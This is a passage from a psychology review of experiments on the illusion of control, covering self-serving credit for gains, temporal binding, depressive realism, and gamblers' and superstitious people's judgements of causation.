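Bias could enter through the threshold, and the third experiment showed that experience can move it. Before the shapes task, half of the 54 participants learned to avoid mild electric shocks by pressing the right button. Each of the others received the same shocks as a partner in the first group but could not prevent them. In the shapes task, which had no shocks, the helpless group's threshold in the model was about 1.1 standard deviations higher, meaning they needed more evidence to infer control. They also gave the same answer for both colours more often, though this difference was only just reliable in a one-sided test.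 Their predictions were not reliably less accurate (61% against 65%).

These participants had recently been in a situation where nothing they did mattered, and they learned the kind of expectation that the previous section described. It made them less ready to infer control in an unrelated task, so Ligneul and colleagues provide evidence of a general but pessimistic expectation. Because the experiment had no group without shocks, it cannot show whether learning to avoid shocks made the other group too ready to infer control.

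Conspicuous events also influenced people's judgements of control. Only one of the two rules that gave control allowed the same shape to appear twice in a row, and people inferred control more often under that rule (82% against 76% in the first experiment). They seem to have learned that a repeated shape was a sign of control, and sometimes chose colours that would produce a repeat.

The model explains the illusion less well in button-pressing tasks. If a light comes on 75% of the time whatever a person does, the actor and spectator both learn to predict 75%, so the model implies that she should claim no control. People in this situation nevertheless claim a good deal of control. If she presses the button on every trial, the two sets of predictions are identical, and the model again gives her no evidence of control. Yet people who nearly always press have some of the strongest illusions.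 They may not use the spectator's predictions, or they may replace them with a guess about how rarely the light comes on by itself.

### Other people and extra effort

Outcomes often depend on other people as well. In *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, 103 people each did a task with another person and judged which of them controlled the result. They were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more likely to name themselves when their own actions had recently been followed by consistent results. The researchers also predicted that participants would be less likely to claim control when the other person's actions were followed by consistent results. A bias could therefore come from paying too little attention to the other person, for example if a woman at the crossing does not notice that somebody pressed the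 button before she arrived.

*The resource elasticity of control* also considers how control depends on investment, calling control elastic when investing more would make success more likely. In its treasure-hunting game, a model in which people estimated both how controllable an environment was and how elastic that control was explained their behaviour better than a model with controllability alone. People also differed in their prior beliefs about both.

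A strong prior belief in elasticity could sustain an illusion of control despite evidence against it. Suppose a woman believes that an outcome never happens without her influence, and that there is a 50% chance she can influence it. If she expects any real influence to work at the first attempt, she can conclude from one failure that she has none. If she thinks that half of the things she can influence need more effort than she has made, one failure lowers the probability that she has influence only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or a third, and gives her a reason to try harder. Someone who takes a useless remedy for a complaint that clears up by itself could reason in the same way, and think the dose was too low until she recovers.

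## Do people claim good outcomes more readily than bad ones?

If someone judges her control only by how well outcomes match her actions, her judgment should not depend on whether the outcomes are welcome. If she presses a button and wins £5 a second later, she has as much evidence that the button works as if she had lost £5. If she claims the win more readily than the loss, something other than the match must be influencing her, and the obvious explanation is a wish to think well of herself. That wish would also lead her to deny responsibility for losses she had caused, whereas a general belief in her own control would lead her to claim both wins and losses.

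A judge with no such wish could still claim wins more readily than losses. She might pay more attention to wins, and so notice more often when they coincide with her actions. Good outcomes may also be better evidence of control, because people usually act to bring them about. Suppose she controls half of the events, and things turn out well 80% of the time when she has control and 50% of the time when she doesn't. After a good outcome, the probability that she had control is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%. After a bad one, it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. She should therefore take credit for most successes and blame most failures on something else. An experimenter can remove this second reason by making good outcomes equally common with and without control.

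### Gaining and losing points

Gomes-Ng and colleagues tested this with 371 undergraduates in New Zealand. On each trial, a student clicked on a yellow circle as often as she liked. After one to three seconds the circle vanished, and she gained 10 points, lost 10 points or saw no change, each on a third of the trials. On half of the trials the circle vanished only at her next click, so the click caused the event. On the rest it vanished at a moment the computer chose. She then picked a purple circle for "I did it" or an orange one for "I didn't do it", and gained another 10 points if she was right or lost 10 if she was wrong.

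Because students got this feedback on every trial, they could learn what real control looked like. Their accuracy started near chance and reached about 80% by halfway through the session. The researchers analysed only the second half.

Instead of d′ and c, they used two measures that serve the same purposes but come from odds. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, these are

log d = ½ log[H/(1 − H) × (1 − F)/F]

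log b = ½ log[H/(1 − H) × F/(1 − F)]

Higher values of log d mean better discriminability. A positive log b, like a negative c, means that a person claims events too readily.

| | Pattern across events | Chance of so large a difference if events had no effect | Share of variation due to the type of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability (log d) | Slightly higher after gains | 8.5% | 0.7% |
| Bias towards "I did it" (log b) | Clearly strongest after gains | Less than 0.1% | 3.8% |

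Students could not know while clicking whether a gain or a loss was coming, so their clicks must have coincided with losses as often as with gains. Gains were also no more common when students had control, and a correct answer earned the same after a gain as after a loss. By the standard of the task, claiming gains more readily than losses was a mistake, though a small one.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues think the result supports a self-serving bias, but they did not measure self-esteem or any other motive. They also suggest that gains and losses simply have different effects on behaviour. In an experiment they cite, losing money influenced people's choices three times as much as gaining the same amount. The students did not judge losses more accurately than gains, although an earlier team had proposed that people might do so if losses matter more to them.

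### Why were better performers more biased?

The researchers also split the students by accuracy. The 187 students who were right on more than 70% of trials of every kind counted as high performers, and the other 184 as low performers. The high performers had the stronger bias towards "I did it".

Gomes-Ng and colleagues argue that this counts against the view that illusions come from failing to notice that events are unrelated, since on that view the people who notice best should have the weakest illusions. It need not favour the grandiosity hypothesis, though, because tracking the evidence well can itself produce a bias in this task.

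Students clicked about twice a second. Suppose a student clicks regularly at this rate and cannot detect a gap of less than a tenth of a second between a click and an event. She will recognise nearly every event she caused, because it follows a click at once. But 20% of randomly timed events will also fall within a tenth of a second after a click, and she cannot tell these from her own. If she says "I did it" whenever an event seems to follow a click immediately, she might have a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Out of every 118 claims, 98 are then correct, so claiming these events is the right policy.

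| | Hits | False alarms | Events claimed | log d | log b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive student | 98% | 20% | 59% | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| Inattentive student | 65% | 55% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Both invented students claim about the same number of events, but the attentive one scores three times as high on this measure of bias. High performers may therefore have looked more biased because they followed the timing closely and rarely missed an event they had caused.

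The effect of clicking also suggests that students were tracking coincidences. With four clicks a second, 40% of the computer's events would fall within a tenth of a second after a click. Students who clicked faster made more errors on trials without control. The correlation between clicking rate and accuracy was −0.45 for gains, −0.44 for losses and −0.25 for no change. It was stronger, at about −0.65 for all three, when the researchers replaced clicking rate with the number of these trials that contained any click. They had no record of the time between each click and the event, so they could not check whether the false claims followed the closest coincidences.

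Students claimed influence over gains more than losses, even though the coincidences were equally common for both, so sensitivity to timing doesn't explain the difference. High performers did this too. The type of event accounted for 6% of the variation in their bias, compared with 3% for low performers. A student can therefore track her influence well and still claim it more readily for gains than for losses.

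### What pigeons report

The procedure comes from an experiment that Killeen published in 1978. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) describes it. Pigeons pecked at a lit key, which sometimes went dark because of a peck and sometimes independently of the pecking. Two side keys then lit up. Pecking one earned food if the bird had caused the change, and pecking the other earned food if it had not.

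The pigeons were right on 80% to 90% of trials. They were more likely to peck the "I did it" key when the change had closely followed their last peck, and they favoured whichever key offered more food. Killeen concluded that superstition reflects bias rather than a failure to detect what causes what. The pigeons' bias towards the key with more food can be explained without assuming that they think highly of themselves.

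Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated the experiment with six pigeons, in some conditions replacing the key going dark with food or three seconds of darkness. The birds favoured the "I did it" answer only when they already preferred the key on that side. They were worst at telling whether they had caused the event when it was food, even after extra training, perhaps because eating disrupted their memory of what they had just done. A welcome outcome can therefore make judgements of control less accurate, whereas it should make them more accurate if it simply drew more attention to its cause.

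### Credit for hits and blame for misses

Points in the click experiment depended on luck, even when a click triggered them. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, studied a game in which success sometimes depended on how well people played. A cartoon mole appeared on a touchscreen for less than a second, and the player tried to hit it as close to its centre as possible. In "skill" periods, she succeeded if she hit inside a hidden circle around the centre. In "random" periods, she succeeded half the time, wherever she hit. Each period lasted about 29 trials, and the periods switched without warning. After each of 560 hits, she said whether skill or chance was deciding the result.

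The researchers sized each player's circle to contain half of her hits from an earlier session. They recruited 66 people and analysed 51, excluding those who did no better than guessing or nearly always gave the same answer or confidence rating. Nearly all of the 51 said "skill" more often after a success than after a failure. Participants judged skill periods more accurately after successes and random periods more accurately after failures.

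Okamoto and colleagues built a model to find out why. It compares each hit with a subjective threshold θ, the radius within which the player thinks a hit should succeed. If a hit inside that radius fails, or a hit outside it succeeds, the model counts an error of 1, and otherwise 0. Errors are evidence that chance is deciding, and they add up in a running total z:

new z = α × error + γ × old z

P("random") = 1 / (1 + e^−(z + β))

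The error sensitivity α is the weight of a new error. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old total that the player keeps. A negative value of the constant β tilts her answers towards "skill". Both α and β can differ between successes and failures, so the model has six parameters for each player.

The largest distortion was in θ, which averaged almost twice the true radius, so players judged many poor hits good enough to succeed. If a player's hits scatter around the centre in a two-dimensional bell curve, a circle that contains half of them will contain 94% when its radius doubles. The table shows how often an outcome would then surprise her, and so look like luck.

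| Outcomes that look like luck | With the true circle | With a circle twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in skill periods | 0% | 88% |
| Failures in random periods | 50% | 94% |
| Successes in skill periods | 0% | 0% |
| Successes in random periods | 50% | 6% |

A player with the true circle treats successes and failures alike, while one with the wide circle attributes nearly all of her failures to luck but hardly any of her successes. This error alone is enough to produce both halves of the self-serving pattern.

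The second source of bias, which the researchers call a positivity bias, is that α and β differed between successes and failures. The constant β was more negative after successes, so players leaned towards "skill" whenever they succeeded. But α was also larger after successes, which had the opposite effect, because an unexpected success counted more strongly as a sign of chance. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that players gave these successes more weight because they were more informative. The table supports this. For a player with the wide circle, surprising failures are almost as common in skill periods as in random ones, so they are weak evidence of chance, but surprising successes happen only in random periods.

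The researchers removed one part of the model at a time and compared scores that penalise poor fit and extra parameters. The full model scored 464 on average, where lower is better. Using one α for successes and failures raised the score to 483, using one β raised it to 502, and fixing θ at the true radius raised it to 526. The distorted threshold therefore mattered most. However, removing α and β separately may understate the positivity bias, since each can partly make up for the loss of the other.

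### How much of this would a rational player show?

Despite the calibration, players succeeded on 56% of trials in skill periods and 50% in random periods, so success was slightly better evidence of skill than failure was. If the two kinds of period are equally likely, the probability of skill is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.50), or 53%, after a success and 0.44/(0.44 + 0.50), or 47%, after a failure.

This difference of six percentage points in probability is a weak reason to change one's answer. But a player with no other evidence who always gave the likelier answer would say "skill" after every success and "random" after every failure, so people's answers can differ much more than their beliefs. Players did have other evidence, including where their finger had landed and what had happened on earlier trials, so the six points should have changed their answers only when that evidence was almost evenly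 balanced.

Okamoto and colleagues also simulated an unbiased agent on players' actual hits and feedback, giving it the true threshold and the same α and β for successes and failures. It was accurate after both successes and failures. But it had exact information about which hits had landed inside the circle, while people could judge this only roughly from a quick tap and a glance.

A rational player with a rough sense of her own accuracy has to rely partly on how well she expects to do. If she expects to succeed 75% of the time when skill decides, she should put the probability of skill at 60% after a success and 33% after a failure. Her answers would look self-serving but follow correctly from her expectation, so the question is whether that expectation was reasonable. Players learned the correct answer on each of 80 practice trials, which gave them some opportunity to find out that they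 would succeed only about half of the time.

The model cannot fully distinguish a player who overrates her aim from one who thinks the game is more generous than it is. The researchers consider overrated aim more likely because of the practice trials. They also point to the earlier session, in which players had guessed how many points each hit deserved. Players with poor aim overestimated their scores, while the best players slightly underestimated theirs. As with the over- and underestimates of control in the study by Gino and colleagues, noisy information could produce this pattern even if players were not flattering themselves.

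The payment rules may also have helped make players' answers less accurate after failures. Players believed that a correct answer earned a point only if they had also hit the mole, so they had less reason to think hard after a miss. This doesn't explain why they tended to err towards blaming luck.

If players overrated their aim, their flattering belief differed from the one the grandiosity hypothesis describes. They recognised skill and random periods about equally often, so they had no strong general tendency to claim control. Their belief in their ability led them to claim control over successes and, just as readily, to deny it over failures.

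### Do actions and bad outcomes seem further apart?

People's ratings of their own agency mostly agree with these results. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments with pleasant and unpleasant sounds, emotional faces, and wins and losses in gambling games. In most of them, people reported more control over the good outcomes. The outcome seems to matter more than the person's mood, since stress did not change people's ratings for neutral outcomes in the one such study the review describes.

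Ratings might reflect what people like to say about themselves. Some researchers have therefore measured temporal binding, the effect that Legaspi and Toyoizumi modelled, in which a voluntary press and its result seem closer together in time than they are. Yoshie and Haggard (2013), in *Negative emotional outcomes attenuate sense of agency over voluntary actions*, had people press a key that produced cheers and laughter, screams and retching, or neutral sounds. The press and the sound seemed further apart when the sound was unpleasant.

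*It's Not My Fault* (Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2012) had found much the same with money. 22 people learned that one tone meant winning 500 yen, another meant losing 500 yen and a third meant neither. Pressing a key then produced one of the tones a quarter of a second later. People perceived a longer gap between the press and the tone when the tone meant a loss, while wins did not differ from neutral outcomes. The tones came in random order, so people could not have known when they pressed that they would lose. The loss must have changed their impression of the timing afterwards.

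Later experiments cast doubt on these findings. Moreton, Callan and Hughes (2017), in *How much does emotional valence of action outcomes affect temporal binding?*, asked 80 people to estimate the delay between a key press and a smiling, neutral or sad emoticon, and 89 others to do the same with photographs of happy or mostly disgusted faces. The estimates did not depend on the expression in either experiment. Other people rated the emoticons and faces as at least as pleasant or unpleasant as the sounds Yoshie and Haggard had used, so weak pictures do not explain the result.

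Moreton and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with the same sounds and 24 people. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant sounds was in the same direction but much smaller (0.24 standard deviations instead of 0.77), and could easily have been due to chance. A study would need about 140 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the original estimate was probably too high, but there may still be a smaller effect.

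The positive findings also differ on when the effect occurs. In a follow-up, *Effects of emotional valence on sense of agency require a predictive model*, Yoshie and Haggard found the effect only when people could predict whether the sound would be pleasant. *Emotional valence, sense of agency and responsibility* (2016) reported that pleasant sounds strengthened one part of the effect only when people did not expect them. Takahata and colleagues had found weaker binding for losses that people could not predict.

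It is also unclear how much perceived timing reveals about judgements of control. Moreton and colleagues cite two studies in which it did not correlate with people's reports of agency, and Kaiser and colleagues note that attention and the predictability of the delay also affect perceived timing. Time perception therefore adds little to the evidence for a self-serving bias, which comes mainly from what people say about their control.

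### Could attention to good outcomes explain the difference?

Yon and colleagues accept that people report more agency over good outcomes than bad ones, but suggest this need not be self-serving. People may pay more attention to good outcomes and so become more sensitive to chance correlations between those outcomes and their actions. They did not test this, because the cursor experiment had no good or bad outcomes.

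An effect of attention would work like the change in gain that Blackburne and colleagues proposed for expectations, so students should be both more accurate and more biased after gaining points. Gomes-Ng and colleagues found a clear increase in bias after gains but only a slight, unreliable increase in discriminability. Among high performers, discriminability was reliably higher after gains than after no change. These results are compatible with some effect of attention, but a lower threshold for claiming gains would explain the main finding more simply.

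The timing of the click experiment is another problem for this explanation. A student did not learn that she had gained points until the circle vanished, after her last click, so attention to the gain could not have sharpened her perception of that click. At most, it could have changed how she remembered the click or how she weighed the memory.

Researchers could settle this by recording the time between the last click and the event on every trial, then plotting how often people claim to have caused gains and losses at each gap. If attention amplifies the evidence, people should claim more gains than losses when the event closely follows a click, but hardly any more when the gap is long. If people simply need less evidence to claim a gain, they should also claim more gains than losses at medium gaps, where the evidence that the click had an effect is weak.

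## Do people with depression, gambling problems or stronger beliefs in their agency judge control differently?

The two hypotheses make different predictions about who has the strongest illusions of control. If illusions come from a general belief in one's own powers, people who hold that belief strongly should claim control more often than others, even when outcomes match their actions poorly. If illusions come from tracking matches between actions and outcomes, they should depend mostly on how many chance matches a person comes across and how much weight she gives them, and little on her opinion of herself.

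Most researchers who have compared groups gave them no control and looked at who claimed the least. But a low rating can have several causes. The four invented participants below rate their control from 0 to 100 in two tasks, one in which they have no control and one with a ΔP of 0.75.

| | Rating with no control | Rating with a ΔP of 0.75 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical participant | 30 | 70 | 40 |
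| Rates everything lower | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Tells the two tasks apart better | 20 | 75 | 55 |
| Responds less to evidence | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The participant who rates everything lower differs from the typical participant only in bias, while the one who responds less to evidence is a worse judge of control. But in a study with only the first task, the last three participants would look equally realistic.

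### Beliefs about one's own agency

Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum (2024), in *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency*, compared 195 people's beliefs about their agency with their ability to detect control in an online experiment. On each of 200 trials, two dots moved around in separate circles for four seconds, and the participant could slightly influence one of them with her mouse. She then picked the dot she thought she was influencing and rated her confidence. The program reduced her influence after correct answers and increased it after mistakes, to find the amount she needed to be right 75% of the time. A high value of this detection threshold means low sensitivity to control.

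The researchers also measured metacognitive sensitivity, or how well people's confidence followed their accuracy. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that would produce a person's confidence ratings if that person had full access to the evidence behind their choices. Participants also completed the 13-item Sense of Agency Scale, which gives separate scores for positive and negative beliefs about one's agency.

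| Correlation with | Positive agency beliefs | Negative agency beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′) | 0.11 | −0.24 |

People who were worse at detecting control had somewhat more negative beliefs about their agency, but the correlation was 0.19, which accounts for only about 3.5% of the differences between people. Neither measure was clearly related to positive beliefs. This may be partly because answers to the positive items were less consistent with one another, which made the score noisier.

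The threshold's link with negative beliefs almost disappeared when Veillette and colleagues controlled for metacognitive sensitivity. Its effect fell from 0.19 to 0.07, and the data were compatible with values from −0.12 to 0.26. Metacognitive sensitivity kept most of its effect when they controlled for the threshold. They suggest that people base their beliefs about their agency on the evidence of control that they can consciously monitor. However, they had not planned this analysis, and they point out that beliefs could instead influence how people perform.

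The experiment does not test the grandiosity hypothesis, because a forced choice between two dots cannot measure readiness to claim control. Suppose one dot gives a participant an amount of evidence x, the other gives y, and she picks the dot with more. If she is inclined to see control everywhere, she might add a constant g to both. She would still pick the same dot, because x + g is greater than y + g whenever x is greater than y. Her threshold would therefore be the same as that of an equally sensitive participant without this inclination.

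More relevant evidence comes from experiments that measured both beliefs and illusions. Tobias-Webb and colleagues gave their students a questionnaire about what they thought their lives depended on, and the answers did not predict how much control the students claimed over a light bulb. In *Superstition predicts perception of illusory control*, Griffiths and colleagues gave 160 students a similar questionnaire after a button-and-light task. Their data were at least five times more probable if beliefs about control over one's life were unrelated to the illusion than if they were related. Both results count against the grandiosity hypothesis, although a questionnaire about life in general may miss a belief that matters in a button-pressing task.

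### Are depressed people sadder but wiser?

In Alloy and Abramson's 1979 experiments, depressed students judged their control over a light more accurately than nondepressed students did. Many psychologists concluded that depressed people lack the flattering beliefs that mislead everyone else, an idea known as depressive realism. Later research found a much smaller difference, which has several possible causes.

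In 2012 Moore and Fresco combined 75 studies of depressive realism, with 7,305 participants in total. The overall effect was only 0.07 standard deviations. It was 0.15 in studies without an objective standard of accuracy and 0.03 in studies with one. Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell (2018) note in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample* that depressed people also overestimated their control, by nearly as much as people without depression.

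*Les jugements de contingence chez les individus dépressifs et non dépressifs* (Bujold, Henry and colleagues, 2018) covers only judgements of contingency, in 16 studies with 1,167 people. Depressed people were more accurate than non-depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations on average. Their advantage was 0.22 when there was no contingency, but they were less accurate by 0.30 when the contingency was 75% or 100%. This last figure comes from only seven comparisons and could be due to chance (p = .07), but it differs reliably from the result for no contingency.

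Someone who judged control more accurately than other people would do so whether she had a lot of it or none. Depressed people's results look more like those of the invented participants who rate everything lower or respond less to evidence. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) found the same pattern in psychiatric patients with major depression, who overestimated their control less than other people when they had none but underestimated it when they had some. The patients gave lower ratings in the task without control largely because they thought the outcome had occurred less often. Someone who remembers fewer lights also remembers fewer lights that followed a press, so her illusion of control can be weaker even if she is no more modest about her influence.

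Bujold and colleagues also found that depressed people were more accurate than nondepressed people when somebody else was in the room (0.22) but not when they were alone (−0.05). The researchers suggest that being watched makes a lack of control more threatening to nondepressed people's self-esteem. That would favour the grandiosity hypothesis, but the difference was not quite reliable (p = .08), and only 12 comparisons involved people who were alone. People might also claim more control in front of an observer without believing they had it.

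### Acting less, or leaving out the gaps

Depressed people may also have weaker illusions because they press the button less often and so see fewer chance pairings. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) tested this with 49 psychology students. After each of 50 flashes, the students tried to make the next one come quickly by pressing the space bar. Whatever they did, the next flash came after one second on 76% of trials and after five seconds on the rest.

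Students with more symptoms of depression pressed less often (a standardised effect of −0.52) and rated their control slightly lower (−0.27, p = .057). The effect of depression on ratings shrank to −0.06 when the researchers adjusted for how often students pressed, so pressing less often accounted for most of the difference.

In a second study, Blanco and colleagues used instructions to change how often people pressed. The 103 people told to obtain the flash pressed on 65% of trials, and the 95 told to test their control pressed on 48%. Symptoms of depression no longer predicted people's ratings of control. This supports the explanation, though not conclusively. The two groups' average ratings were 31 and 26, a difference of only about one standard error, so the instructions had a much clearer effect on pressing than on the illusion. Few participants had severe symptoms, and the study did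 not include clinical diagnoses.

Venkatesh and colleagues describe another explanation, proposed by Msetfi and colleagues. In button-and-light tasks, several seconds pass between trials, and during these gaps nobody presses the button and the light stays off. A participant who counts the gaps as trials will overestimate her control. Suppose the light comes on after 15 of her 20 presses and on 15 of the 20 trials when she does not press. The real ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. If she also counts 40 gaps, the light came on in only 15 of 60 cases without a press, and ΔP becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

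Msetfi and colleagues found that nondepressed people had a stronger illusion than depressed people only when the gaps were long and the light came on often. They concluded that depressed people don't take the gaps into account, perhaps because they are dwelling on their own thoughts. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* goes further and argues that nondepressed people were right to claim control, given the gaps. This is a generous reading, because people had no opportunity to press the button during the gaps, so the gaps could not show what happens when one chooses not to press. But if depressed people do leave out the gaps, they look realistic because they take in less information.

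Venkatesh and colleagues tested 28 people with clinical depression and 39 without it, under conditions that should have maximized the difference between the groups. The gaps lasted 15 seconds, the light came on in 30 of 40 trials, and half of the participants first thought about the causes and meaning of their mood. Depressed people claimed as much control as the others, whether or not they had thought about their mood first. But with so few participants, the study would probably have missed an effect as small as the 0.22 that Bujold and colleagues found.

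### Newer evidence on depression

In the preregistered study *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the button-and-light task with 246 online workers and 134 undergraduates. There were three conditions, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. In two of them, the light came on in a quarter or three-quarters of trials whatever people did. In the third, people had some control, and the light came on in three-quarters of the trials in which they pressed the button.

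Symptoms of depression were not associated with a weaker illusion of control in either sample. Online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control more, which the researchers suspect was due to anxiety. Depression also made no difference to how accurately people estimated their own scores on an intelligence test. The experiment included a condition with real control, so it could have shown whether depressed people judged control better or just claimed less of it, but it found neither.

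Some recent evidence favours depressive realism. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people with few symptoms of depression rated their control at 14.9 on average when they had none, and those with more symptoms rated it at 1.2. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = .047). In *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, Yeung, Lam and Chan (2026) combined 130 articles with 33,043 participants and found that, across all kinds of judgement, depressed people were slightly less accurate than others (by 0.09 standard deviations). They were more likely to be realistic in tasks about control or contingency, and less likely when their depression was severe.

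Yeung and colleagues also found that depressed people looked inaccurate more often in studies that did not mention depressive realism, so researchers' expectations may have influenced which results they looked for or published. Overall, the evidence suggests that people with mild symptoms of depression may claim slightly less control when they have none. It doesn't show that they are better at telling when they have control, which would have to be true if flattering beliefs mislead everyone else, as the grandiosity hypothesis claims.

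### Gamblers treating imaginary patients

Gamblers often overestimate their influence over games, but this could be a belief about gambling rather than a general tendency. To test this, Orgaz, Estévez and Matute (2013), in *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, gave gamblers the doctor task, which does not involve betting. They recruited 49 people in rehabilitation for pathological gambling and 51 visitors to their laboratory's website. Each participant decided whether to give a drug to each of 100 patients, 80% of whom recovered whether or not they received it.

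| | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamblers | 63% | 71 |
| Website visitors | 60% | 57 |

The difference in ratings is about half a standard deviation. Across both groups, people who gave the drug more often rated it higher (a correlation of 0.42). But the gamblers gave it about as often as the visitors, so acting more often cannot explain their higher ratings. They must have interpreted similar evidence differently or used the scale differently.

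Orgaz and colleagues think that gamblers overestimate causes in general. This would fit the sensitivity hypothesis better than the grandiosity hypothesis, since people have little reason to flatter themselves about an imaginary drug. It would also fit Monson and colleagues' finding that people with worse gambling problems were more likely to think one box luckier than another. However, Orgaz and colleagues tested only a useless drug, so their study can't show whether gamblers give higher ratings in general or are worse at telling useful drugs from useless ones. Gamblers would rate an effective drug 14 points higher than other people do in the first case, and the same as others do in the second.

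The gamblers were also more often men (42 of 49) than the visitors were (27 of 51). Orgaz and colleagues point out that women had shown stronger illusions in earlier studies, so this difference should have worked against their result. They had no information about participants' education. The study cannot show whether people prone to the illusion take up gambling or whether gambling makes them prone to it. The task also differs from real gambling, in which wins are rare, so it provides little evidence about why people keep betting.

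### Do superstitious people act differently or judge differently?

Superstitious people could have stronger illusions because they act more often or because they read the same evidence differently. Griffiths and colleagues describe an experiment by Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015), who let people decide how often to give a useless drug to 40 patients. Those with the strongest paranormal beliefs gave it more often and rated it higher. When the researchers adjusted for how often people gave the drug, paranormal belief no longer predicted the ratings.

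That seems to show that superstitious people differ only in how they act. But Griffiths and colleagues object that the same people may tend both to act often and to overinterpret what they see, so removing the effect of one tendency would remove much of the effect of the other. They instead tried to keep people's behaviour the same by telling students to press a button on about half of 40 trials. The students pressed on 55% of trials on average, and the light came on about 60% of the time whether they pressed or not.

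The students then rated their control from 0 to 100 and filled in a 25-item questionnaire about superstitions, such as the belief that lucky charms improve one's luck. The researchers excluded seven students whose presses had happened to match the light unusually well or badly. The others gave an average rating of 35. More superstitious students tended to give higher ratings (the correlation was 0.22, or 0.23 after adjusting for small differences in pressing and in experienced contingency). The 36 students who gave ratings below 10 scored 0.83 standard deviations lower on superstition than the other 117.

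The more superstitious students tended to think they had less control over their lives (a correlation of −0.25), so their superstition does not seem to reflect a high opinion of their own powers. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that these students gave more weight to the times when a press and the light occurred together. The researchers also cite studies in which superstitious people avoided repetitions when they made up random sequences, perhaps because they underestimate how often coincidences happen. If so, a chance pairing would look more meaningful to them than to others.

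Presson's earlier study found no clear link between paranormal belief and overrating a key's effect. The two results are compatible, since a weak link could easily go undetected in his 91 students. In an interview for Dolan's *An altered 'perception of illusory control'* (2018), Griffiths proposed that seeing false causes and acting often reinforce each other. Superstitious people see a cause where there is none, then keep testing it by acting often, which produces more coincidences. He also cautioned that the students had no personal stake in the light, unlike people who pray or consult omens at important moments.

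The experiment also provides some evidence against a simple version of the sensitivity hypothesis. The ΔP that students happened to experience had a standard deviation of 0.06, or 6 points on the rating scale, while their ratings had a standard deviation of 25.5. If each extra 0.01 of ΔP had added one point to a student's rating, the correlation between ΔP and ratings would have been about 0.24. It was 0.01, and with 153 students a true correlation above about 0.17 is unlikely. Chance differences in the overall contingency therefore do not explain why some students had stronger illusions than others, although differences in the weight students gave to particular coincidences might.

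### Separating bias from discriminability

Like Orgaz and colleagues, Griffiths and colleagues tested only a relationship with no contingency and used a scale that starts at zero, so they can't tell whether superstitious students are worse at distinguishing real from illusory control or more ready to report control. The studies by Blanco and colleagues and by Venkatesh and colleagues have the same limitation. The study by Veillette and colleagues has the opposite limitation, because everyone controlled one of the two dots and only discriminability could vary.

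Experiments that include conditions with and without real control, like those of Dev and colleagues and the 2010 study of patients, can show whether groups differ in bias or in how well they discriminate between the conditions. If one group's ratings are lower than another's by the same amount in both conditions, the groups differ in bias. If the gap between its ratings in the two conditions is smaller, it discriminates less well. Measuring both in each person requires many judgements per person, as in the cursor experiment.

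The most direct test of the grandiosity hypothesis would therefore give participants in the cursor task the Sense of Agency Scale, or a better measure of how highly people rate their own powers. If the hypothesis is right, people with high scores should have a lower c at the same d′, and should claim more control even when the dot follows their hand poorly. If they only made more false alarms on close matches, the result could reflect either a belief that raises the gain or closer attention to the match. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, like the one between detection thresholds and negative agency beliefs, researchers would need about 215 people, more than four times as many as took part in the cursor experiment.
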